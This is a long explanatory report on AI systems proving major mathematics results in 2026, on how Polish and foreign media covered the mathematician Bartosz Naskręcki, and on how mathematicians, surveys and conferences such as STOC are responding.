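The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it.

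Naskręcki spoke to the Polish Press Agency the next day at the Economic Forum in Karpacz, a conference in south-western Poland. According to Nauka w Polsce, he called the result "an absolute breakthrough" and said mathematicians now had a tool that could solve the hardest problems they could imagine. He was ready to cross Navier–Stokes off the list of seven Millennium Prize problems, which would leave five because Grigori Perelman had already solved the Poincaré conjecture.

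He rejected the idea that mathematicians had no further part to play in such problems. He said this was the time for them to throw themselves into solving problems, because some fields were speeding up and new ones were appearing. This is an argument for using the tools while people can still contribute, but it doesn't show that they will be able to contribute for long.

In a longer interview with Nauka w Polsce, published on 13 September, he described the situation in mathematics as "terrible chaos". He said people had suddenly gained "a tool that is catching up with us in thinking", the ability that had seemed to make them unique in the universe. He still called the solution to his problem a victory for humans working together with machines.

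### Less work for referees

Naskręcki disagreed when the interviewer said that checking OpenAI's 160-page paper for invented steps would probably take months. Mathematicians traditionally send a paper to referees, who read the argument and can miss mistakes. OpenAI had also supplied the proof in Lean, so a computer could check every step. He said such a proof is much harder to write than an ordinary one but takes less human effort to assess.

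Naskręcki thinks a person must still check the theorem's header, the part of the Lean code that states what the proof establishes. For Navier–Stokes, this means confirming that the code describes the right equations and the right kinds of starting flow and force. A theorem that allows an outside force is different from one that doesn't, but Lean would accept a valid proof of either.

At one point in the interview he went further and said Lean guaranteed that a statement was "formalised correctly". Taken literally, this contradicts his Hanoi notes, where he says the most important misconception to break is that code which compiles must be correct mathematics. His remark about the header reconciles the two accounts. He was probably simplifying for a general audience, as he may have done with the calculator remark.

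He also said that until a few months earlier, models had produced "mindless scribbling" that nobody had a right to believe. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in March, when he called GPT-5.4's solution good mathematics. He may have meant only that nobody could trust a model's long proofs without checking them.

Besides checking for errors, referees judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether the paper credits earlier work. Naskręcki acknowledged that mathematicians had not yet worked out good practices for proofs of this kind. In Karpacz he had said that traditional scientific confirmation would take a long time, since press reports and documents posted online were not yet official publications. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the theorem was true long before a journal or prize committee accepted it.

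### Credit and the company's motives

Lean could not settle who deserved credit for the solution. Some of the mathematicians who had worked on the problem had used language models, and Naskręcki explained the suspicion that OpenAI had trained later models on their ideas. He said he did not know all the details, but he had looked at the competing solutions and found them neither identical nor entirely separate. He added that research groups working on the same problem often reach similar solutions independently, and he didn't say which explanation he believed. OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work of the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, according to Live Science.

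He expected the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the million-dollar prize, to spend many weeks deciding how to treat the case. The dispute is also relevant to his own work, because he had been trying out research ideas on OpenAI's models since at least March. A mathematician who does this may later find it hard to show where an idea came from.

In the September interview he said that OpenAI had wanted the publicity and did not particularly care about developing mathematics. He offered no direct evidence for this. OpenAI had said it would not claim the prize, which is consistent with wanting publicity but also with other motives. The million-dollar prize would have made little difference to the company if Naskręcki was right that the training alone had cost 15 million.

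He compared the effort to the Moon landings, counting the billions that companies had invested in AI over several years. The comparison works only with that investment included, because the Apollo programme cost more than 20 billion dollars at the time, over a thousand times his figure for the cost of training.

### Whether people need to understand mathematics

Naskręcki admitted in the same interview that human understanding of the Navier–Stokes proof was "weak at the moment", and he thought mathematicians could spend years analysing it. A traditional referee has to follow an argument to approve it, so somebody other than the author normally understands a proof before mathematicians rely on it. With Lean, mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody has read from beginning to end.

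He expected a flood of AI-made proofs and asked, without answering, whether people must understand mathematics for it to be useful and whether they must even develop it themselves. An engineer can safely apply a true theorem without knowing its proof, so people don't always need to understand mathematics for it to be useful. But mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can use elsewhere, and they can't reuse a method they don't understand. His June example of n² + n + 41 illustrates this on a small scale.

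He said some of his colleagues were beginning to think that doing classical mathematics entirely without AI would soon stop making sense. He implied that the reason was competition. If models can prove many conjectures, a mathematician who works without them risks spending years on a result that someone else obtains in days. This argument is stronger for people who want to be first to prove something than for those who want to understand or learn a subject, and in June he had told his audience to try a problem themselves for three to five minutes before turning to AI.

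On 16 September, according to WP Tech's *Sztuczna inteligencja a matematycy. Czy grozi nam ponura przyszłość?* (2026), he asked whether there would still be mathematicians in five, ten or twenty years, or whether mathematics done by people was in decline. The question sounds gloomier than his answer in Karpacz a week earlier, but it is weak evidence that he had become more pessimistic, because he had been asking audiences similar questions since February.

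### The Riemann hypothesis and efforts to read its proof

By October Naskręcki was publishing tools for reading machine-checked mathematics. His website *Native first-order arithmetic* (2026) covers 4,318 results, mostly in number theory, with their proofs "opened up for reading". Visitors can trace which earlier results each proof uses and switch between exact formulas and more readable notation. This shows how a proof fits together, but readers still have to work out why its main idea succeeds. Komisja Informatyki i Automatyki PAN's *AI for Science* (2026) also lists a lecture by him in Poznań on 23 October, titled "The AI revolution in mathematics – the beginning of a new era".

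The need for such tools soon became much greater. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Nauka w Polsce's *Dowód hipotezy Riemanna uzyskany z pomocą AI przeszedł niezależną weryfikację* (2026) describes a four-page note with about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day, after first establishing exactly what statement the code proved. Naskręcki had said that people must still make this check.

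In August 2025 he had said that no model of the time would find a way to prove this conjecture. Four days after the release, in Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz o dowodzie na hipotezę Riemanna* (2026), he said the proof was correct to a standard that traditionally written proofs do not usually reach. He also said that its form was "still far from ideal", that it was very hard to understand, and that mathematicians still lacked a deep understanding of all its ideas.

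The length alone was a serious obstacle. Reading 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirms a shorter version of 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November. Reading the shorter version at the same pace would take less than three days, although nobody can understand a difficult proof at that speed.

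Naskręcki responded by making an interactive map of the whole Lean proof. It places statements with related content near one another, shows how they connect, and links each to its source code. He hoped the map would help people tidy the code and understand its structure, and he was working on a way to zoom in on parts of the argument. He wrote that he was reading pieces of the proof "with bated breath" and that it was like watching alien species of animals, whereas in March he had praised GPT-5.4's solution for feeling almost human.

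### From his own problem to the whole discipline

His worry about reliability has changed most since March, when only someone who knew the answer could tell GPT-5.4's correct run from the others. If a model can also write its proof in Lean, a mathematician can recognise a correct run without knowing the answer. The model may still fail often, but if the formal statement is right, the failures waste computing time instead of misleading anyone. The fragility he described in March therefore matters much less in practice, though only for questions that a model can state and prove in Lean.

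His worry has also shifted from whether machines understand mathematics towards whether people do. He could judge GPT-5.4's work against his own solution, but he had no solution of his own to compare with the proofs of September and November. His work on maps and readable notation suggests a new job for mathematicians, explaining results that machines have found, but he has not said whether he thinks models will eventually do that better too.

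His view of who makes discoveries changed further in the autumn. In July he had warned students against saying that an AI had proved something autonomously, because in his own project a person had set the goal and approved the result. In November he spoke of a "deep structural change" in mathematics. He said that AI models would at least take part in more and more discoveries, and would probably soon make some entirely on their own. He called this a great challenge, but also a hope for much faster scientific progress. In June he had still wanted people to keep "the choice of direction", but a model that makes discoveries entirely on its own would choose at least some directions itself.

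## How the story was reported in Poland and abroad

Polish outlets covered Naskręcki's part in writing FrontierMath in the summer of 2025. When GPT-5.4 solved his problem the following March, coverage came mainly from the United States and India and mostly presented him as a sceptic whom a machine had proved wrong. Readers who first heard of him then would have got a misleading idea of his earlier views.

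### National pride in the summer of 2025

The university's July press release, which Research in Poland carried in English, opens with the worry that AI is taking over human roles and presents mathematics as the exception. The press office credits researchers at the university's AI centre with showing this, and describes the centre as becoming a key place for research on the limits of AI. The release never mentions Epoch AI, which built and runs the FrontierMath benchmark, or OpenAI's funding. A reader could easily take FrontierMath for a study the university had helped to lead, when in fact one of its mathematicians had been among the thirty or so at Berkeley.

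Scientific American had recently described the same meeting as one where mathematicians struggled to outsmart a machine. In its account, o4-mini solves Ken Ono's doctoral-level question in about ten minutes, while in the Polish account the same model fails on almost everything. The accounts differ largely because Scientific American described the mathematicians trying out questions on the model, while the university reported a score on the questions they kept.

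The Polish Press Agency's August interview, by the journalist Ludwika Tomala, gave readers a fuller picture. Science in Poland, Polskie Radio and Research in Poland (2025) published English versions of the same interview. The coverage still showed some national pride, with two of the headlines beginning "Polish mathematician", but it now presented Naskręcki as a local expert explaining a difficult subject. All three versions include his forecast that AI would solve most of the hardest problems within two to three years, and report that models had solved four of the 50. That number had risen to eight by October, when Epoch AI compared models again.

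The university's tone changed too. Its press office had called human expertise in mathematics irreplaceable. Two months later, in its September bulletin, Wydział Matematyki i Informatyki UAM announced that Naskręcki had been a guest on the university's podcast. The topics included whether AI would kill creativity or help people develop, and whether people would still be able to compete in a few years with an OpenAI model that had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

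### Two solved problems in one announcement

In March 2026, Epoch AI reported that two versions of GPT-5.4 had each solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved one whose author Epoch AI didn't name. The announcement was easy to misread because its subtitle mentions only one newly solved problem and both versions have the same score, 38%.

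GPT-5.4 Pro's shortcut apparently came from the 2011 preprint (a paper made public before journal review) that the problem's author hadn't known about. Epoch AI didn't explain how the model found the paper. It may have come up in a web search or been in the model's training data. The standard test offers no web search, but Epoch AI has sometimes tested Pro models in other ways. When it allowed searching in its October 2025 comparison, it explained that looking up mathematical papers was legitimate because the problems weren't public. So the model probably broke no rule. Mathematicians often use old papers, and seeing that a forgotten result applies to a new question can be the hardest part. But the solution is weak evidence that the model could have done the work the author meant to test.

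A news report of 6 March covered only this case. The surviving copy, longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), doesn't mention Naskręcki. The reporter called the problem "previously unsolved", although its author has the answer and Epoch AI had written only that no model had solved it before. The reporter also wrote that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31% of Epoch AI's challenges, but that score was for Tier 4 alone. The university had made the same kind of mistake with o4-mini's 6.3%.

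The reporter concluded from the preprint that all AI models are "sophisticated search engines". Naskręcki's problem would have counted against this claim, because he had never published the result behind it and there was probably no paper to find. Naskręcki had compared the model's solution to AlphaGo's Move 37 on 5 March. Two people who read the announcement within a day of each other could therefore form opposite ideas of what GPT-5.4 had done.

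These two are easy to confuse with an open problem set by the mathematician Will Brian, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved later in March. Epoch AI says that Barreto and Price, the users who first obtained the solution, may become Brian's co-authors on any resulting paper.

| Problem | Version that solved it | Was the answer known? | Notable circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naskręcki's Tier 4 problem | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Yes, to Naskręcki | One success in eleven runs |
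| Another author's Tier 4 problem | GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes, to its author | The model apparently used a 2011 preprint |
| Brian's open problem | GPT-5.4 Pro first, then others | No | Epoch AI published the full transcript |

Only Brian's problem was unsolved in the usual sense. Nothing in Epoch AI's account supports the conclusion that GPT-5.4 looked up Naskręcki's answer in an old paper, which a reader would draw if they treated the two Tier 4 cases as one.

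### Garry's List and the converted sceptic

Garry's List, the website of the American investor Garry Tan, presented the episode as a conversion story. Its article is undated but probably appeared between 8 March and the middle of the month, since the writer dates Naskręcki's first post to "this week" and mentions an event that took place three days after the record.

The Garry's List account is the most informative in the press and also one of the most exaggerated. Its opening summary includes the 1-in-11 success rate. Further down, the writer explains OpenAI's access to the benchmark, compares the scores on held-out problems with the rest, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the open problems, and keeps the preprint case separate from Naskręcki's. Garry's List also reprints his long follow-up post, including his remark that language models' reasoning is still fragile. No other account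 of his problem from that month is known to include the remark.

The writer's commentary contradicts much of this material. The writer says Naskręcki "publicly staked his reputation" on AI's inability to do deep mathematics, then reversed his position "completely, without equivocation". The writer also says he "didn't retreat into caveats or qualification", but Naskręcki does add caveats in a post that appears a few paragraphs later.

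The article quotes Naskręcki's prediction from the August interview that "new, crazy mathematical ideas" would be the last domain left for mathematicians, but omits the forecast he made just before it, that AI would soon solve most of Tier 4. This omission matters more than the article's adjectives. With the forecast included, Naskręcki would have looked like someone who had expected this to happen and was surprised by how early it came, which makes a less dramatic story.

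The article also contains smaller errors. The writer credits Naskręcki with writing problems with Ken Ono and Ravi Vakil, but the university had said only that he worked alongside them, and at Berkeley they were judges. The writer describes a "near-doubling in months" on Tier 4, from 18.8% to 38%, but this compares the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 with the Pro version of GPT-5.4. Between the two Pro versions, the score rose from 31% to 38%.

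Tan had a reason to like the story. The article's writer claims to be one of the technology executives who became convinced by coding with AI that human-level AI is close, and the article includes a post in which Tan makes the same claim in nearly the same words. But Garry's List also printed the evidence against its interpretation of the story, so a patient reader could correct that interpretation.

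### The Indian reports

Indian outlets covered the story in mid-March. *Mathematician spends 20 years building 'unsolvable' problem* (Sharma, 2026) appeared on the news app Inshorts on 15 March, and NDTV and NewsBytes had published their own versions by the following day.

According to the headline of the three-sentence Inshorts item, GPT-5.4 solved the problem "on 11th attempt", but in the text Sharma correctly reports eleven attempts and one success. He also writes that Naskręcki had said AI couldn't solve the problem. No such statement by Naskręcki is known, and it would contradict his August forecast.

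NDTV's *"Deeply Impressed": Polish Researcher Stunned After AI Cracks 20-Year Math Problem* is longer and in some ways careful. It gives the success rate, calls it "modest", and cites unnamed "experts" who warn that AI systems often need several attempts, a lot of computing power and people to check their work. It leaves out Naskręcki's own warning, which is more specific.

Sharma and NDTV both give the number eleven, which suggests that they could have found Naskręcki's warning. The number appears in neither his post of 5 March nor Epoch AI's announcement, which mentions only ten additional runs. It comes from his follow-up post and the eleven-run report, so Sharma and NDTV must have got it from one of these or from someone who had read them. Along the way, his interpretation of the figure was left out. Without it, one success in eleven can sound like a minor flaw in a triumph, whereas Naskręcki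 took it as a sign that the model had been working at the very edge of its ability.

NDTV also seems to have received a similarly incomplete version of the August interview. It reports his view that even mathematicians with doctorates might need weeks to find an approach to the problem. In the August interview, he had said at least a month and had also made his forecast. Yet NDTV reported that "for years" he had believed such tasks to be beyond AI.

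The newsletter Think Ahead With AI dramatized the runs the most. It lists one failure after another until "Attempt #11", as if the model had kept returning to the problem until it solved it. It also claims that the problem required a 13-page proof. Naskręcki's own solution is 13 pages long, but the test asks only for a number.

### Common claims and the record

| Claim | Where it appeared | Record |
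|---|---|---|
| He spent 20 years making the problem | Garry's List, Sharma, NDTV | He spent about 20 years on the ideas behind it, proved the result about eight years before, and finished the question in 2025 |
| The problem was "unsolvable" | Garry's List, Sharma | He had solved it himself; he made it hard for the models of spring 2025 |
| He said that AI could not solve it | Sharma | In August 2025 he expected AI to solve most of Tier 4 within two to three years |
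| GPT-5.4 succeeded on the 11th attempt | Sharma, Think Ahead With AI | It succeeded in one of eleven independent runs |
| For years he thought such tasks were beyond AI | NDTV | The calculator remark was less than eight months old |
| He called AI "just" a calculator, or "nothing more" than one | Sharma, Garry's List | He said it was "still like" one; "just" was the university's word |
| He built the test to prove that AI could not reason | Garry's List | He wrote one problem for a benchmark that Epoch AI uses to measure progress |
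| He changed his mind completely | Garry's List | He changed his mind about understanding and kept his doubts about reliability |

Press reports gradually exaggerated the claim about the twenty years. Naskręcki himself used the verb "curated", which is unusual for a mathematics problem and can be misunderstood. The Garry's List article explains that he spent the time building up the necessary knowledge, but its headline refers to a "20-Year Math Problem". NDTV then wrote that he had spent nearly two decades "crafting" the problem. In the summary above the article, which NDTV labels as AI-generated and reviewed by its newsroom, the problem "took nearly 20 years to design".

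The word "unsolvable" may come from the university's July press release, which reported that Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, believed the problems would remain "unsolvable by AI for many years". Garry's List paraphrased Tao's forecast and described Naskręcki's problem as "engineered to be unsolvable". The Inshorts item attributed the forecast to Naskręcki and dropped the time limit. Nobody can prove that the word spread this way, but the claim became stronger at each stage.

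Naskręcki is partly responsible for the phrase "on the 11th attempt". He called the successful run "run 11" in his follow-up and labelled it "Final" in his report. Epoch AI reported only that the success came in one of the ten additional runs, so it could have been any run from the second to the eleventh.

The runs were independent, so their order doesn't affect how to interpret the result. If the model's real success rate was one in eleven, a twelfth attempt had only a 9% chance of succeeding, though someone who believes the model succeeded through persistence would expect it to succeed again. Another eleven runs would all have failed about 35% of the time, since (10/11)¹¹ ≈ 0.35.

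NDTV's "for years" is hard to defend even as a loose summary. The mathematicians finished Tier 4 in May 2025, so Naskręcki had known these tasks for less than a year when GPT-5.4 solved his. He had also been publicly open to the idea that AI might do much more. He promised in the abstract of his February lecture, four weeks before the solution, to discuss whether AI was close to surpassing mathematicians.

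### Little coverage in Polish until September

A limited search found no Polish press reports from March 2026 about GPT-5.4 solving Naskręcki's problem, though it may have missed coverage, especially on radio and in local papers. Polish public media had reported the previous summer that he was helping to write the test. Although the model's solution was bigger news, the reports found came from abroad.

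The difference in coverage may be because Naskręcki announced the result in English on X, whereas the Polish coverage of 2025 had started with a press release and an agency interview. There is no evidence that any editor avoided the story because it contrasted with the July press release, in which Naskręcki had said that machines couldn't replace Polish mathematicians' skills.

Polish media returned to him in September, after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Tomala interviewed him again for Nauka w Polsce, under a headline that begins with his name, followed by the claim that the AI breakthrough in mathematics is changing the rules of the game in science. Three days later WP Tech used one of his questions as the starting point for an article, with the question of whether a gloomy future awaits us as its headline. Neither headline presents him as a convert. Polish journalists now treated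 him as an expert they could ask about other people's results, and national pride in their coverage had largely given way to concern about what would become of mathematicians.

The foreign reporters knew Naskręcki from one event. To present it as a change of view, they needed an earlier opinion, and his calculator remark was short, quotable and available in English. His August forecast was also available in English, but it would have spoiled the contrast. Polish readers, by contrast, could read in August 2025 what he expected from AI and in September 2026 what he thought of its greatest success so far, but they may never have heard that a model solved his own problem in between.

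## How other mathematicians are revising their views

Naskręcki became known abroad because a model solved his problem. Reporters had no such reason to call the mathematicians who wrote the 28 private Tier 4 problems that no model had solved by March 2026. Public accounts of mathematicians changing their minds therefore come largely from people who have just been surprised, and leave out those who tried a model and got a useless answer.

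### A survey of graduate students and postdocs

Three young mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*). They asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". Of the 266 people who answered, 186 (69.9%) said it had gone down.

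The figure is hard to interpret. Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an informal temperature check and spread it through mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond. The question doesn't mention AI as the cause, and some respondents were also worried about funding. The timing also matters, because the form opened on 17 September 2026, just after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, and almost everyone had answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

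Brandenberger and colleagues first surveyed only graduate students in their own department, but both of their surveys took place in September 2026, so they can't show how opinions of the models have changed over a longer period. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) includes a smaller survey of which tools people use, but only 18 respondents named one. No survey of established mathematicians has turned up, so the evidence about their views is testimony from those who chose to speak or were asked by a journalist.

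### Surprise at what the models can do

Ken Ono had much the same experience as Naskręcki ten months earlier, when o4-mini solved his doctoral-level question at a meeting in Berkeley and he alerted the other participants. He told Scientific American that he had "never seen that kind of reasoning before in models" and found it frightening because it was what a scientist does. Yang Hui He, a London researcher on AI in mathematics, thought the model was doing more than a very good graduate student would, but also said it had mastered "proof by intimidation", stating everything so confidently that people might be afraid to question it.

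A doctoral student in Berkeley changed their mind at the same meeting. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, posted on the same day as Naskręcki's post about his singularity, seewoo5 (2026) recalled not believing OpenAI's announcement that its o3 model had scored more than 20% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. At the meeting, the models solved many of the participants' problems within 15 minutes. In 2025 the student would have been surprised by a single correct answer on Tier 4, but by March 2026 was not surprised by a score of 31%.

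seewoo5 still saw a limit. No AI had solved a major open problem that most mathematicians had heard of and many had tried. That was true for about ten more weeks. In mid-May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives nearly 2n pairs, since each point away from the edge has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős knew that a cleverly scaled grid does somewhat better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better than that. The model showed that some do. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in its field, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

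Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, had changed his view in September 2025 because of his own research. He works on oracle separations, which show that one kind of quantum computation can do something another can't when both can consult the same black box. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), Aaronson describes telling GPT-5 how he knew its first answer was wrong. After a few rounds, it gave him something useful. He concluded that the model almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper but could help a researcher who was stuck. His claim was more modest than Naskręcki's, although his problem was a real research question that he hadn't already answered.

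In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture from a paper that the set theorist Will Brian wrote with Paul Larson in 2019. Epoch AI reports that the two couldn't solve it then or in several later attempts. Brian had said in advance that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal and fairly likely to raise new questions. After the AI solved it, he still planned to write up the solution, perhaps with further work based on the AI's ideas, so he did not value the problem less because a machine had solved it.

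A reader commenting on Epoch AI's announcement compared the model to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people, implying that the users' well-chosen prompts had led it to the solution. But the prompts probably don't explain the result, since other models also solved the problem in Epoch AI's own set-up.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto changed his emphasis more than his opinion. After a test of research problems in February 2026, described below, he said that the models had done better than he expected. He also told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that in five years he expected to be doing the best work of his life. In an essay he imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and guides to explain them, and argued that mathematicians would rush in and ask questions.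 By August he was giving a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at an OpenAI meeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he described a future with little incentive to keep human experts. He thought this extreme outcome unlikely but wanted mathematicians to act.

### Forecasts and how long they lasted

In Research in Poland's July 2025 press release, Terence Tao expected the FrontierMath problems to resist AI for many years, and Igor Pak thought some might last up to 50 years. Fourteen months later, Epoch AI began the run in which GPT-6.1 Sol solved every Tier 4 problem it was given. The forecasts can't be scored on the seven problems Epoch AI had removed as faulty, but both men were wrong by a wide margin about the rest of Tier 4, the hardest tier.

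Tao later made a more accurate prediction. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, he said mathematicians were "very, very close" to seeing a major result proved and verified that no human could understand. The Riemann proof fitted that description four months later.

Other judgements from that summer were soon out of date. In August an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related question about prime numbers, and Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. That may have been accurate at the time, but it was a poor guide to events in November. The same month, Schneier (2026) argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". He limited the claim to the short term, but the Navier–Stokes solution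 followed within weeks.

The number theorist Matt Baker (2026) explains in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that he was about to write a blog post when he heard that Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalised in Lean. He was about to write again the next week when the Navier–Stokes news broke. He gave up waiting and published what he had before going to bed.

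Mathematicians still disagree about what comes next. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal at the congress and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. Yu Deng, another medallist, expected people to supply the theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details. He said mathematicians would redefine what counts as a technical detail as the models improved.

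History supports Deng's view, because mathematicians handed over arithmetic and then algebraic manipulation to machines without running out of work. But his view depends on there always being some work that machines do worse than people. Several mathematicians at the congress thought this would be theory-building, the invention of new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman replied that people had said the same about contest problems and then about research problems. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence so far was consistent with either outcome.

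### Models as research assistants

Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, described his use of language models in August 2025 and again a year later. In *Large language models in math*, Pixton (2026) reports using them fairly often but estimates that they speed up his research by no more than about 15%.

The models save him time on programming, diagrams and literature searches. In 2025, for example, he suspected that every connected graph (a network of points and links) should have a natural vector space whose dimension equals the number of the graph's spanning trees (sets of links that join all the points without forming a loop). An idea like this is hard to find by keyword, but a model led him very close to what he wanted. Still, such tasks never took up much of his time. If they had filled 13 hours in every 100 and a model did them all instantly, he would get only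 his 15% gain in speed. He spends most of his time understanding the mathematics, and the models do little to shorten that work.

He finds the models good at catching simple mistakes but poor at explaining papers. They have hardly helped him solve problems. He once asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested, and it returned a four-step argument. The first step contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas (intermediate results) with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent several days trying to repair them before finding a better argument himself. Even so, he thinks that in 2026 some uses of the models began, on balance, to improve his understanding.

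Pixton names the unit distance result as one of his favourites among AI's famous successes, but these successes didn't change his practice much because many of his own questions are open-ended. He wants "a good formula" for something, or a good description of it, and there may be no statement to prove or disprove.

Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, relies on the models more. He pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and uses it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. But he first decides what a project is about and which methods to try. He now uses a model to find the results he needs, where before he might have had to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that many colleagues use AI as a search engine like this, and feel less threatened by it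 than by a system that proves theorems.

The respondents to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues describe the same uses with more mixed feelings. One spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and an AI then immediately found a shorter, correct one. The respondent was upset and stopped doing such proofs by hand. Another was getting more done but had become "much more pessimistic about the future", expecting the models to take over the remaining tasks within a year or two. A third noticed that after getting five ideas from a model, it is hard to keep looking for a sixth.

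The models also affect people who don't use them. A research group told a visiting student about a problem it was working on, and the student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Several respondents said they had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work, in case someone gave the problem to a model. Mathematicians have always worried about rivals, but a rival used to need the relevant expertise and several months to solve a problem like this.

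Money is a further source of inequality. Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves. In March, seewoo5 was definitely not recommending that students spend $200 a month on a model. By July, a post on the Xena Project, a blog about computer proofs, called doctoral students crazy if they weren't paying that much.

### First Proof and what its graders found

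Eleven mathematicians set up First Proof, the test whose first round impressed Litt, because they doubted that existing benchmarks measured what they needed from an AI assistant. In February 2026 they published ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave anyone a week to prove them with AI. Unlike FrontierMath, the test required proofs, not just correct numbers.

OpenAI's system appeared to prove five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Together they solved perhaps eight. The best publicly available models had solved only two in the organisers' trials, and outside groups solved one more. Either the companies had better models than they were selling, or they used their models better, or people had helped, though Google denied any human intervention.

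For the second round, the organisers insisted on running the models themselves. Four systems took part, and paid experts met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the answers. They accepted a proof if a journal would have asked for at most minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system, built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. GPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The winning system was built around the same OpenAI model, but when stuck it could consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini.

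Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, concluded that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. This is fair if "top mathematicians" means the best specialist for each problem, but the problems covered such a wide range of fields that hardly any single mathematician could have solved six of them. With only ten problems, a system that solves six could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the size of the improvement since February, when public models had solved three different problems, is uncertain.

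Several people who ran the test remained critical after seeing the results. Lauren Williams of Harvard said that many citations were missing, which one might call plagiarism if a person had done it. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford objected to the cost, which in some cases reached almost $1,000 for a wrong answer. After the first round, he had also been struck by how hard the output was to check. The models made mistakes that no person who understood the words would make, sometimes deep inside a tedious calculation.

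Abouzaid's complaints about the writing continued into the autumn. In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that one can do calculus with complex numbers consistently across it. This settled a famous question in geometry. The paper was written with Claude and is nearly 100 pages long. Quanta Magazine quotes Abouzaid as calling it "so poorly written" that he expected it to cause difficulties.

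### New rules for papers and jobs

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, decided that a correct proof was no longer enough evidence that its authors understood their subject. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes authors who use AI to solve important problems without knowing why anyone studies them, and who couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

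STOC's rules for 2027 allow authors to use AI freely if they disclose any substantial use. Its *Call for Papers* limits each person to five submissions and requires all authors to be human and named. They must post the paper publicly and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining it. An author must present the talk in person, although AI may help with the slides. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

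This reverses the usual priorities, since referees have traditionally forgiven a dull speaker with a good theorem. The video is imperfect evidence because an author can rehearse a script, nobody asks questions, and reviewers don't have to watch it, but it is harder to fake than a written introduction. A respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues independently proposed the same requirement for journals.

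STOC's organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The public list contains 1,665, or nearly 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members, even with a limit on submissions per author.

Departments that hire mathematicians and theorists have a similar problem. In "How Will We Judge?", posted on the blog *Computational Complexity* on 19 November 2026, Lance Fortnow wrote that he hated having to judge theorists but that departments had to decide on admission, hiring and promotion. A group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

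The proposal assumes that after July 2026, people can learn little about an author from a long list of papers. It removes the reward for producing dozens of papers with AI, which some survey respondents feared would become the standard for getting a job. But it favours people who had already published a lot by then over, for example, a student who began in 2025 and has few earlier works to show.

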